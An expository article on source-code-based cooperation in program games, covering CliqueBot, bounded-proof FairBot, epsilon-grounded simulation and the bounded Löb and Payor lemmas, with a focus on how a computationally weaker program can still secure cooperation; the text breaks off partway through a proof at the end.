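# Source-code-based cooperation between agents of unequal computational power

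## Programs that read each other before they play, and what it means for one to be weaker

Source-code-based cooperation is cooperation between programs that read each other's source code, the text of their instructions, before they act. Game theory usually assumes that a player cannot see how the other player will decide. But a program can disclose its whole decision procedure in advance, and a second program can choose its action based on that text. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the study of such encounters open-source game theory. They have in mind both software agents and institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws.

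One of the two programs may have a few seconds on a small machine, while the other has a data centre. The weaker party is the player whose program can search, run or read less. A is the weaker party's program, and B is the stronger party's.

### The dilemma and the program game

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's first.

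| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way (it "dominates"), so two players who reason like this get 1 each when both could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead, and any four payoffs in the same order give the same result. Reputation doesn't change this, because the game happens only once and the payoffs already include everything the players care about.

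In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses C or D, and the two actions fix the payoffs. X(Y) denotes the action that program X returns after reading program Y, so if the players submit X and Y, the outcome is (X(Y), Y(X)). The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D, so CooperateBot against DefectBot gives (C, D), with payoffs of 0 and 3. Every program has to stop and return an action, and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, heavily penalizes any program that doesn't.

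Tennenholtz also introduced the solution concept, program equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning a pair of programs where neither player gains by switching alone. Two DefectBots form one, since any program earns 0 or 1 against DefectBot, and DefectBot already earns 1. The program game is interesting because it also has better equilibria.

### A program that cooperates only with its own copy

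Tennenholtz's first example uses John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. The example program compares the two submitted texts, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Later authors call it CliqueBot.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs return C and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are less than 2, so neither player can gain by switching, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome of a game played only once.

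Tennenholtz proves a more general result, which can help or hurt a weaker party. The same construction can support any payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure while the other punishes it. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not determine its terms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player must get at least 1. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player expects 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first player still has no reason to switch, because switching brings at most 1.

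CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects over differences in text that don't affect what a program does. If one of two copies has an added comment, a note for human readers that the machine skips, both programs still follow the same rule. But their texts no longer match, so both defect and each player gets 1. An extra space has the same effect, as does writing "if the texts differ, defect, else cooperate" in place of "if the texts match, cooperate, else defect". *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) credits the program to R. P. McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, who found it independently. Howard wrote it in BASIC and McAfee in the notation of recursion theory, the mathematical theory of computable functions, so their two programs would have defected against each other.

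A designer could give the program a list of acceptable texts, but the list would cover only opponents that the designer anticipated. This limitation is unfortunate for the weaker party, because comparing two texts takes almost no computation. The stronger party has to submit an exact copy of the weaker party's text and leave its extra power unused.

### FairBot and the proofs it searches for

A more forgiving test depends on what the opponent does. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that two programs of this kind "reason about each other's behavior, not each other's syntax." *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced one such program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. The paper's main version searches through proofs of any length, which no physical computer can do. Critch limited the search,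 and his version is the relevant one here.

FairBot with proof budget k, written FairBotₖ, reads the opponent's program X and searches all proofs of at most k symbols for a proof of "X(FairBotₖ) = C". If it finds one, it returns C. If it doesn't, the search has failed and it returns D. Critch and his co-authors later renamed this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls it DupocBot.

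The proofs are written in a fixed proof system, which consists of a formal language, axioms, and rules for deriving new lines from earlier ones. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, or an extension of it. These systems can express claims about what a program returns as claims about numbers, because any program text can be encoded as a number. "CooperateBot(FairBotₖ) = C" is one such claim, and proving it takes little more than observing that CooperateBot returns C on every input.

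Critch measures the length of a proof in symbols rather than lines, because a single line could be too long for any computer to store. Critch and colleagues illustrate the scale with a mirror-image program that searches for proofs of defection. With a budget of 10 symbols, it cannot prove even that DefectBot defects, because the proof does not fit. A budget of a billion symbols, about 200,000 pages, is more than enough. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so the search always fails if the budget is smaller than the length of that sentence.

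Bounded provability puts this into a formula. For a sentence φ, the expression □ₖφ states that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. If φ is the sentence that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot, then □ₖφ is false for k = 10 and true for k = one billion. FairBot's rule now fits on one line:

FairBotₖ(X) = C exactly when □ₖ[X(FairBotₖ) = C].

When the search fails, □ₖφ is false, and either φ is false or it is true but its shortest proof is longer than k symbols. FairBot defects in both cases.

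### Why a small budget is safe

A proof system is sound if every sentence it proves is true. FairBotₖ cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If the proof system is sound, the opponent does cooperate, so FairBotₖ is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects.

The argument does not depend on the size of k or on the opponent's resources, because no amount of computing power can produce a proof of a false sentence in a sound system. Critch and colleagues prove the result for all opponents and all budgets, and Duclaux and colleagues have since proved it again in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. If B has a million times A's budget, B's designer can use that advantage to study A's code in detail, or to write B in a style too tangled for A to analyse, but the tangled code makes A's search fail, and A then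 defects.

The budget matters when the opponent would in fact cooperate. Against CooperateBot, FairBot with a tiny budget finds no proof and defects, which gives FairBot's owner 3 and CooperateBot's owner 0. An opponent that cooperates only with programs that cooperate back would also defect, and each player would get 1 instead of 2. FairBot's owner thus receives 2 when FairBot cooperates and 1 or 3 when it defects, but never 0. A small budget makes the weaker party miss chances to cooperate. Critch and colleagues accept this as part of the design, since FairBot is meant to cooperate only when it can verify that its opponent will, and it defects against "spaghetti code" that it can't verify, even if that code would have cooperated.

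The safety guarantee is also more usable than the cooperation guarantees because it holds at every budget. Duclaux and colleagues show that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot at every sufficiently large budget, but their argument does not calculate the threshold. A designer choosing a budget knows that any choice is safe but cannot tell from the theorem how large a budget cooperation requires.

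Safety assumes that Peano Arithmetic is sound, that the routine that checks proofs has no bugs, and that the code on display is the code that runs. Few logicians doubt the first assumption, but the other two are more ordinary worries. LaVictoire and colleagues consider perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of the set-up.

Two FairBots with large enough budgets cooperate with each other, by Löb's theorem, a result in logic. They therefore form a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and a player who switches programs could get 3 only if FairBot cooperated with a defector, which it does not do. Adding a comment to a FairBot's source code does not prevent cooperation, provided the budget leaves room for a slightly longer proof.

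### Four ways of being weaker

The simplest handicap is a smaller proof budget. Program A searches proofs of up to m symbols and program B searches proofs of up to n, with m less than n. Critch's theorem on cooperation allows the two budgets to differ if both are large enough. It also covers programs whose budget grows with the length of the opponent's code. This helps a weaker program facing a long opponent, because the statement it has to prove must identify that opponent.

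The budget limits the length of the proofs but not the time needed to find them. The textbook FairBot tries every string of symbols in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, so this method is infeasible even with a modest budget. Yet Critch and colleagues point out that if the search happened to list the right proof first, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second. Two programs with the same budget can therefore need vastly different amounts of time. A program with limited time also needs a timer that makes it return D, because otherwise it may return nothing.

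Filan took part in a tournament of this sort, which capped the length of the programs and disqualified any that took too long to run. Entrants who could not manage a clever analysis used simple text checks instead, such as searching for a phrase that signalled cooperation. Filan thought these checks were better than nothing, but they are easy to fool. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program in an earlier tournament contained the words that other programs searched for and defected anyway.

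A program can also reason from weaker axioms. Barasz and colleagues write PA for Peano Arithmetic and PA+1 for PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Both systems prove that DefectBot defects, but only PA+1 proves that PA contains no proof of DefectBot's cooperation. PA cannot prove this, however long the search, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can still cooperate while using different and even incompatible axioms, as long as both systems contain a common core strong enough for the argument. One of the systems in their example includes a false axiom, and the safety argument above does not cover a program that relies on it.

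Lastly, A may be able to read only part of B's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by replacing the opponent's text with a list of programs the opponent might be, each with a probability. Their modified FairBot runs a proof search on every program on the list and cooperates if the total probability of those that pass is high enough. Unlike the original FairBot, it can be exploited, because the actual opponent may not be among the programs that passed, even though each proof is correct. A short budget, a properly timed cut-off and a weaker set of true axioms do not create this risk, because they can only make A's search fail, and A then defects.

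Given B's full code, A can always secure a payoff of at least 1. The direct way to try for 2 is to run B and see what it does, but if A is weaker, it may not have time to run B even once. Can A still secure mutual cooperation if it cannot run B?

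## Choosing a test of cooperation that the weaker party can run

A could find out whether B cooperates by running B, comparing B's source code with its own, or searching for a proof about what B returns. Each test makes different demands on A and on whoever writes B.

### Comparing the texts

CliqueBot's test works between unequal players because only the submitted programs play the game. An owner with a data centre can submit the same short CliqueBot as an owner with a cheap phone, and the two copies cooperate.

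Agreeing on the text is the hard part. Oesterheld told Filan that players who can talk beforehand may simply name a program and ask the other side to submit it too. Agreement becomes much harder when people write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, or when the programs must do more than play one dilemma. If B is a large system that does other work, its owner may be unwilling to replace it with ten lines of somebody else's code.

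A weaker party that requires the other program to be identical to its own also shuts out other cooperative programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares CliqueBot, which applies this test, with four more flexible programs designed to reward cooperation, and CliqueBot fails to cooperate with any of them.

### Running the opponent

A program that tests its opponent's behaviour doesn't need their source code to match. The obvious version runs the opponent's program with its own source code as input and copies the result, so it returns C against CooperateBot and D against DefectBot. Against a copy of itself, it never returns anything, because each run of one program starts a new run of the other.

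Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks this loop with a random draw. The designer picks a small probability ε, and the program, ε-grounded FairBot, follows two rules:

1. With probability ε, return C without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent on ε-grounded FairBot's own text and return whatever it returns.

Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds take place inside the simulations.

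Suppose A and B are both ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.1. With probability 0.1, A cooperates at once. Otherwise it simulates B, which also has a 0.1 chance of cooperating at once and otherwise simulates A. The chain of simulations continues past k draws with probability 0.9ᵏ, which is about 35 per cent for ten draws and less than 0.003 per cent for a hundred. The chain therefore ends with probability 1. The innermost program cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so A always cooperates, and so does B by the same reasoning.

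The average number of program runs, counting the first, is 1/ε, so an ε of 0.1 means ten runs and an ε of 0.01 means a hundred. Filan found this wasteful compared with a proof, whose length does not grow as ε shrinks. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could detect that the chain can end only in C and return C directly, which would itself be a small proof.

### How large ε can be

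A larger ε saves time but rewards defectors. A program that always defects against ε-grounded FairBot earns 3 with probability ε and 1 the rest of the time, so its expected payoff is

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

Cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1 + 2ε on average, so cooperating is a best reply only if ε is at most 1/2. When ε is below 1/2, defecting some of the time is also worse than always cooperating, because a program that defects with probability q earns 2 − q(1 − 2ε) on average, which is highest at q = 0. The threshold depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's 2022 note uses 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting, which gives a threshold of 2/3.

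Unlike the proof-based FairBot, this program is exploitable. Its owner expects only 1 − ε against a constant defector.

| ε | Average runs against a copy | Constant defector's expected payoff | Owner's expected payoff against that defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

The weaker party does not need B's owner to choose a large ε as well, because the chain stops as soon as either program draws its unconditional C. If A uses 0.4 and B uses 0.01, A's computation takes about four program runs on average. Only one of the two probabilities has to be above zero for the chain to end.

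### When B takes too long to run

The average of 1/ε is the number of runs and doesn't include how long each one takes. When A runs B, A must carry out every step B takes. Suppose A has time for a billion steps, and B spends a trillion steps studying A before deciding. Unless A draws its unconditional C, it starts B and runs out of time long before B returns an action. A larger ε helps only by making A cooperate unconditionally more often.

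A timer lets A stop simulating B, but A still doesn't learn what B would have done. A 2026 forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, describes BudgetBot, a program that runs its opponent for at most one second and defects if it has no answer by then. BudgetBot can therefore defect against an opponent that would have cooperated. If B is powerful enough to run A and copies A's move, B finds that A times out and defects. B then defects too, and each player gets 1.

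One reader of the post proposed giving each program a fixed allowance of steps, called gas, which it shares with any program it simulates. This guarantees that A finishes. But A cannot pass on more gas than it has, so it still cannot simulate the trillion-step B to the end.

Whether A can simulate B depends on how long B runs in this encounter, which may be far less time than its owner's computing power would allow. A stronger party that wants a simulating opponent to cooperate can therefore submit a quick program. This requirement is looser than requiring the two programs to be identical, since B can be any program that finishes within A's time.

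Simulation also has an advantage when A can run B's code but cannot understand it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that simulation works on programs such as large neural networks, about which it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything.

### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Cooper and colleagues ask whether simulation-based programs can support all the outcomes that Tennenholtz obtained by comparing program texts. The original ε-grounded programs cannot, partly because they react to only one earlier move and partly because they work poorly with several opponents. For example, with ε = 0.1, a program that simulates two opponents at each step has at most a one-in-nine chance of ever finishing against programs of the same kind.

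The replacement program first draws a random number T, its position in an imagined repeated game. If T is zero, it acts without running anything. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, at every earlier position, then chooses its action based on the whole history. It controls the positions by passing each simulated program a shortened version of its random sequence, so that programs of the same design draw a smaller T and the simulations end.

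If these programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could hold it down to. This is not true in general if each program draws its own random numbers.

In a two-player trust game, a program that acts at random can exploit an opponent that tests it only once. Player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2. Sending doubles the money to 6 dollars, and player 2 then either keeps everything or returns 4 and keeps 2. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if that run returns 4 dollars. Player 2 can submit a program that randomly keeps everything one time in four. The trial run and the real run use different random numbers, so player 1 sends the money three times in four. Player 2 averages 3 dollars when the money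 is sent and 2.25 dollars overall, compared with 2 dollars for always returning 4.

Cooper and colleagues fix this particular game by having player 1 run the other program twice, with independent random numbers, and send the money only if both runs are fair. The same greedy program then receives the money nine times in sixteen and earns about 1.69 dollars on average. Player 2 does not need to simulate anything and can submit a program that is always fair. If the programs shared a random sequence, a single trial run could use the same numbers as the real run and reveal the actual decision. A cheating program could still use private random numbers, but the programs designed for this setting can detect and punish this.

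Extra runs do not solve the problem in every game. In another example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Two pirates who both hire lawyers can force a split of 9 each, so they can deter a defector only if they both react. Without shared random numbers, one may detect the defection while the other misses it. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs without shared randomness cannot sustain full cooperation here unless they use the threat of never halting. With shared randomness, full cooperation is an equilibrium.

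This limit does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0. In that game, each player receives 2 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if the player itself defects. For games with this additive structure, Cooper and colleagues show that the general result holds without shared randomness, so simulation can support any feasible pair of payoffs in which both players expect more than 1. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting adds 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the theorem does not apply, although mutual cooperation may still be possible.

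Achieving this wider range of outcomes takes more computation, which is harder for a weaker party. The new programs simulate every player at every earlier position, so the number of simulations at least doubles at each level. If both programs use an ε below 1/2, their average running time is infinite, even though they finish with probability 1. Storing and reusing each result makes the average finite, and it then grows as a polynomial in 1/ε. A weak machine would need enough memory to store the results, and it would still have to run B.

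### Proving what the opponent does

Duclaux and colleagues observe that a successful simulation is a kind of proof, since the record of a completed run establishes what the program returns. This proof is often very long. For example, a program that counts to a trillion and then returns C takes more than a trillion steps to run, but a few lines are enough to prove that the counting ends and that the next instruction returns C. A proof-based program such as FairBot can use the short proof, so B's running time no longer determines what A can verify.

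B's code has to allow a short proof that B cooperates, and A has to find it. A slow program with a simple structure may be ideal for this test, while a large neural network may be unsuitable even if A could run it in a second.

| Test | What A has to do | What B's owner has to submit | A's expected payoff against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Compare two texts | An exact copy of A | 1 |
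| Simulation | Run B to the end | A program that finishes within A's time | 1 − ε |
| Proof | Find a proof within budget m | A program whose cooperation has such a proof | 1 |

### Letting the stronger party simulate

The two players can use different tests. Oesterheld (2022) proves that ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium. Let A be the proof-based program, B the ε-grounded one, and p the sentence "B cooperates with A". The argument has four steps.

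1. If p has a proof, A finds it and cooperates. This follows from A's rule.
2. If A cooperates, B cooperates. B either returns C immediately or runs A and copies its C.
3. Together, these steps prove that if p is provable, then p is true.
4. Löb's theorem says that a system that proves "if p is provable, then p" also proves p. So p has a proof, A finds it and cooperates, and B cooperates as well.

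This pairing suits unequal players. B either cooperates at once or runs A a single time, and because A never runs B, this simulation does not set off a long chain of others. Running A includes its whole proof search, which may take a lot of computation, but B, the stronger party, does that computation. If the players swapped roles, A would have to run B's larger search and would probably time out.

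Neither owner gains by switching programs. B's owner cannot earn more than 2 because A's FairBot never cooperates with a defector, and A's owner cannot gain by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/2. The stronger party bears the risk of exploitation. If A's owner submits DefectBot, B's owner expects 1 − ε, while a weaker party that uses FairBot always gets at least 1.

A has to prove p, the statement that B cooperates with A. Oesterheld treats B as a deterministic program that receives a string of random bits. For ε = 1/8, B cooperates immediately if the first three bits are all zero and otherwise runs A. The proof only has to cover these two cases, so handling B's random draw takes little extra work and no general theory of probability.

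A could make its task easier still by using CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), a program from Critch and colleagues that searches for a proof of "if A cooperates, B cooperates". Against ε-grounded FairBot, that sentence is step 2, which follows from B's rules without Löb's theorem. Duclaux and colleagues prove that CIMCIC is also unexploitable. Whenever it cooperates, it has found a proof of the conditional, and its cooperation makes the first half true, so the opponent must cooperate too.

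Some stricter proof-based programs limit B's choice of ε. PrudentBot, introduced by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Since ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, Oesterheld relaxes the condition to defection with at least some chosen probability. If A is a PrudentBot that sets this probability at 90 per cent, B passes with an ε of 0.1 or less. With a larger ε, A defects, and B cooperates only with probability ε.

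B's owner also has to be careful with timers. If B stops simulating A after a fixed time and then defects, step 2 no longer follows from B's rules alone. A would also have to prove that its own search ends before B's timer runs out.

Oesterheld's theorem does not cover limited budgets. For simplicity, the 2022 note lets the proof-based programs search through proofs of any length, so it gives no value of m at which A succeeds. The omission is minor for CIMCIC, because the proof of step 2 is a short argument from B's text that should fit within a moderate budget. FairBot's case is harder because its proof of p depends on what A does after finding a proof of p. With a limited budget, A must find that proof within the same m symbols that the proof itself refers to.

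## How a search for proofs leads both programs to cooperate

Suppose both players submit FairBot with the same budget k. A cooperates only if it finds a proof that B cooperates, and B cooperates only if it finds a proof that A cooperates. Since the two programs are identical, the outcome depends on whether FairBotₖ returns C when it reads its own source code. It returns C only if it first finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that it returns C.

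For large k, the program returns C, so both players get 2. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty across several talks what the program would return. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 per cent guessed that the search would fail and the program would return D.

### Why defection looks like the answer

A proof that A cooperates does not need an endless regress, though the most common mistake is to think it does. In the supposed regress, proving that A cooperates requires proving that A finds a proof that B cooperates, which requires proving that B finds a proof that A cooperates, and so on. Such a proof would never end, so it could not fit into k symbols.

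FairBotₖ looks for a proof about FairBotₖ, and that search doesn't depend on how copies with smaller budgets behave. Working upwards from smaller budgets, as some people try to do, therefore doesn't show what FairBotₖ will do, even though one can solve a repeated game in a similar way by starting from its last round.

The program is deterministic and always stops, so only one answer is correct, even though both seem consistent. If it returns C, there may be a proof of this for it to find. If it returns D, there is no such proof, and its rule requires D. Which answer it returns depends on whether a short proof of C exists. If neither answer has a short proof, the search fails and the program returns D.

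### Löb's theorem and unlimited searches

Write ⊢ φ for "the proof system proves φ", and □φ, without a subscript, for the sentence that φ has a proof of some length. Löb's theorem applies to any system that includes Peano Arithmetic:

If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, even a sound system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" (□φ → φ) only for sentences φ that it already proves. If φ is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a consistent system cannot prove it. As *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) explains, people usually read the theorem as a limit on what a system can establish about its own reliability. FairBot puts the theorem to a positive use, because a designer can write a program for which "if φ is provable, then φ" is true by construction.

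Suppose FairBot searches proofs of every length, and let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's rule is to cooperate if p has a proof, so ⊢ □p → p, where □p means "p is provable". By Löb's theorem, ⊢ p. FairBot therefore finds a proof of p and cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev and also give a version for two FairBots with different source code. Let a be the sentence "A cooperates with B" and b the sentence "B cooperates with A", and let ∧ mean "and".

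1. ⊢ □b → a and ⊢ □a → b, from the two programs' rules.
2. ⊢ (□a ∧ □b) → (a ∧ b), from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b), because a proof of "a and b" yields a proof of each half.
4. ⊢ □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b), from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ a ∧ b, by Löb's theorem.

Only the programs' rules enter this argument, so it makes no difference if one designer writes in Python and the other in Lisp.

### The theorem for proofs of limited length

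Löb's theorem doesn't bound the length of the proof in line 5, but a real FairBot stops searching after k symbols. Increasing k changes the sentence the program has to prove, because k is part of its source code. Critch solved this problem with a single theorem that covers every sufficiently large k.

The theorem uses two measures of length. The first is lg k, the number of binary digits needed to write k, which is about 30 when k is a billion. The second is the verification length E(ℓ). If a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove in at most E(ℓ) symbols that such a proof exists.

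Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be an increasing function that a computer can calculate. The bounded version of Löb's theorem has two conditions:

- For some number k₁, the system proves that, for all k > k₁, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true.
- f(k) grows faster than E(c lg k) for every constant c.

If both hold, there is a number k₂ such that the system proves p(k) for all k > k₂.

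For FairBot, p(k) is the sentence "FairBotₖ(FairBotₖ) = C" and f(k) is k. The first condition becomes □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. This restates FairBot's rule, since FairBotₖ searches all proofs of up to k symbols and returns C if one of them proves p(k).

### How the proof works

The proof uses a second budget, s, which is much smaller than k but grows with it. Suppose for now that verification effort is linear, so that E(ℓ) = e\*ℓ for some constant e\*. Then s can be the square root of k, which is about 31,600 when k is a billion.

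1. **Construct a sentence that refers to itself.** A standard result called the diagonal lemma, the logical counterpart of a program that prints its own text, supplies a sentence ψ(k) for which the system proves ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → p(k)). In words, ψ(k) states: "If this sentence has a proof of at most s symbols, then p(k)."

2. **Combine two proofs.** Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most s symbols. Add the proof of the equivalence in step 1. A single general proof covers every k, and applying it to one particular k takes about c lg k symbols, mostly to write k down. The result is a proof of "□ₛψ(k) → p(k)" with about s + c lg k symbols.

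3. **Prove that a proof exists.** To get from there to p(k), the system also needs a proof of □ₛψ(k). It can get one by verifying the supposed proof of ψ(k) line by line, at a cost of E(s) symbols. Together, these pieces form a proof of p(k) with about s + E(s) + c lg k symbols.

4. **Apply FairBot's rule.** When k is large, this total is less than k. So if □ₛψ(k) is true, then □ₖp(k) is true, and by FairBot's rule p(k) is true. The system has now proved "if □ₛψ(k), then p(k)", which is exactly what ψ(k) states. It has therefore proved ψ(k) for all large k.

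5. **Close the loop.** Steps 1 to 4 make up one general proof with a fixed length of N symbols. Applying it to a particular k gives a proof of ψ(k) with about N + c lg k symbols. Once s is larger than this, ψ(k) really does have a proof of at most s symbols. The system can prove that too, and p(k) follows by step 4.

Step 2 uses the assumption that ψ(k) has a proof only to establish a conditional, so the argument is not circular. Step 5 then supplies the proof.

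If e\* is 1,000 and k is a billion, the proof in step 3 is about 32 million symbols long, or 3 per cent of the budget. Step 5 then works if N is below about 31,000. These values of e\* and N are illustrative, as nobody has calculated the real ones.

### What the successful proof leaves out

Only step 4 uses any fact about FairBot, and it uses only the fact that the program returns C if a short enough proof exists. It doesn't matter which strings the program tries first or how many it rejects. The regress never starts because the proof establishes that a certain proof exists and applies FairBot's rule to it, without following A's search for a proof about B's search.

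FairBotₖ could never find a proof that traced the search, because a record of the program trying every string of up to k symbols would be far longer than k symbols. The proof it does find needs only a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of lg k. Doubling k doubles the space available for the proof but adds only one binary digit each time the proof mentions k.

### Variations on FairBot

For two FairBots with slightly different source code, let p(k) now be "both programs cooperate". Adding a few lines to a proof of p(k) turns it into a proof that B cooperates, and the extended proof must fit within A's budget. Setting f(k) to half of k leaves enough room for the extra lines when k is large. Similar arguments also cover unequal budgets, within limits.

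Critch and colleagues use the same allowance for CIMCIC, the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. A proof that both cooperate can be extended by a few lines to prove the conditional that each is looking for, so the bounded theorem applies. CIMCIC and FairBot cooperate with each other for the same reason.

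Self-fulfilling proofs can also lead to defection. CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses FairBot's rule: it defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. If p(k) is "CUPODₖ defects against CUPODₖ", this rule again makes □ₖp(k) → p(k) true. Two CUPODs with large budgets therefore find a proof of defection and get 1 each, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than FairBot. The theorem doesn't favour cooperation; FairBot cooperates with its copy because, as Barasz and colleagues remark, its rule makes it act on a proof of cooperation.

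The theorem also applies to programs that choose their actions at random. Critch and colleagues describe a FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and then cooperates with probability q itself. When q is at least 0.5 and the budgets are large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.9 this minimum is 80 per cent, and it rises to 81 per cent if the programs are known to use independent random numbers.

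### What the proof system has to provide

Critch and colleagues list four requirements for the proof system:

- It can express every computable function, so that it can describe any program.
- It can write the number k in about lg k symbols.
- It allows abbreviations inside proofs.
- It can verify its own proofs at a linear cost, E(ℓ) = e\*ℓ.

The theorem depends on the requirement about writing numbers. If the system wrote numbers as tally marks, a budget of a million would take a million marks, instead of the 20 digits it takes in binary. A sentence naming FairBot with that budget would then be too long to appear in any proof that the program searches.

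The cost of verifying a proof inside the system is harder to settle. Verification means writing a formal proof about numbers which shows that each line of the original proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. Critch's 2016 theorem allows any computable cost, as long as f(k) outgrows it as the second condition requires. Critch thought it reasonable to expect a linear cost, and Critch and colleagues later assumed one, on the grounds that a computer can check realistic formal proofs in linear time.

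If E(ℓ) grew exponentially, say as 2^ℓ, then E(c lg k) would be k^c. FairBot's budget of k does not outgrow k^c when c is at least 1, so the theorem would no longer show that two FairBots cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues replaced the assumption with a theorem for their own proof system, an extension of Peano Arithmetic. They proved in Lean that if a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove this fact in a number of symbols bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. The system also proves this general statement about itself, which step 3 requires because the proof in that step is hypothetical. Their first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself assumed such a bound. They later removed that assumption by proving the bound, which took more than half of their Lean code. Their system also meets the first two requirements, and they don't use abbreviations.

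A polynomial of degree 16 grows quickly, but here it applies only to very short proofs. The square root of k is now too large for s, because its sixteenth power is k⁸. With s = (lg k)², the polynomial is about (lg k)³², which still grows more slowly than k. The second condition of the theorem therefore holds, and two FairBots cooperate at every sufficiently large budget.

As with CooperateBot, the theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value, because Duclaux and colleagues rely partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists without giving its length. The degree-16 bound would not give a practical figure anyway. Ignoring constants, k overtakes (lg k)³² for good only when lg k passes 256, at a budget of about 10⁷⁷ symbols. This figure uses an upper bound on the number of symbols needed and one convenient choice of s, so the real threshold may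 be far lower. If the number of symbols needed grows linearly, with e\* = 1,000, and s is the square root of k, the proof in step 3 fits into a budget of a little over a million symbols.

### Payor's lemma

Critch and colleagues admit that the sentence ψ is hard to relate to the two programs, and they conjecture that a proof of Löb's theorem could do without it. James Payor found a related lemma that needs no such extra sentence. Critch presented it in a 2023 post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*:

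If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) calls a group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it will. By the lemma, if the group cooperates whenever there is a proof that it is trustworthy, then it cooperates.

The proof uses two rules. Under necessitation, if the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Under distributivity, if "y → z" and y are both provable, then so is z.

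1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). If x is true, then any conditional that ends in x is true.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the two rules. If cooperation is provable, so is trustworthiness.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
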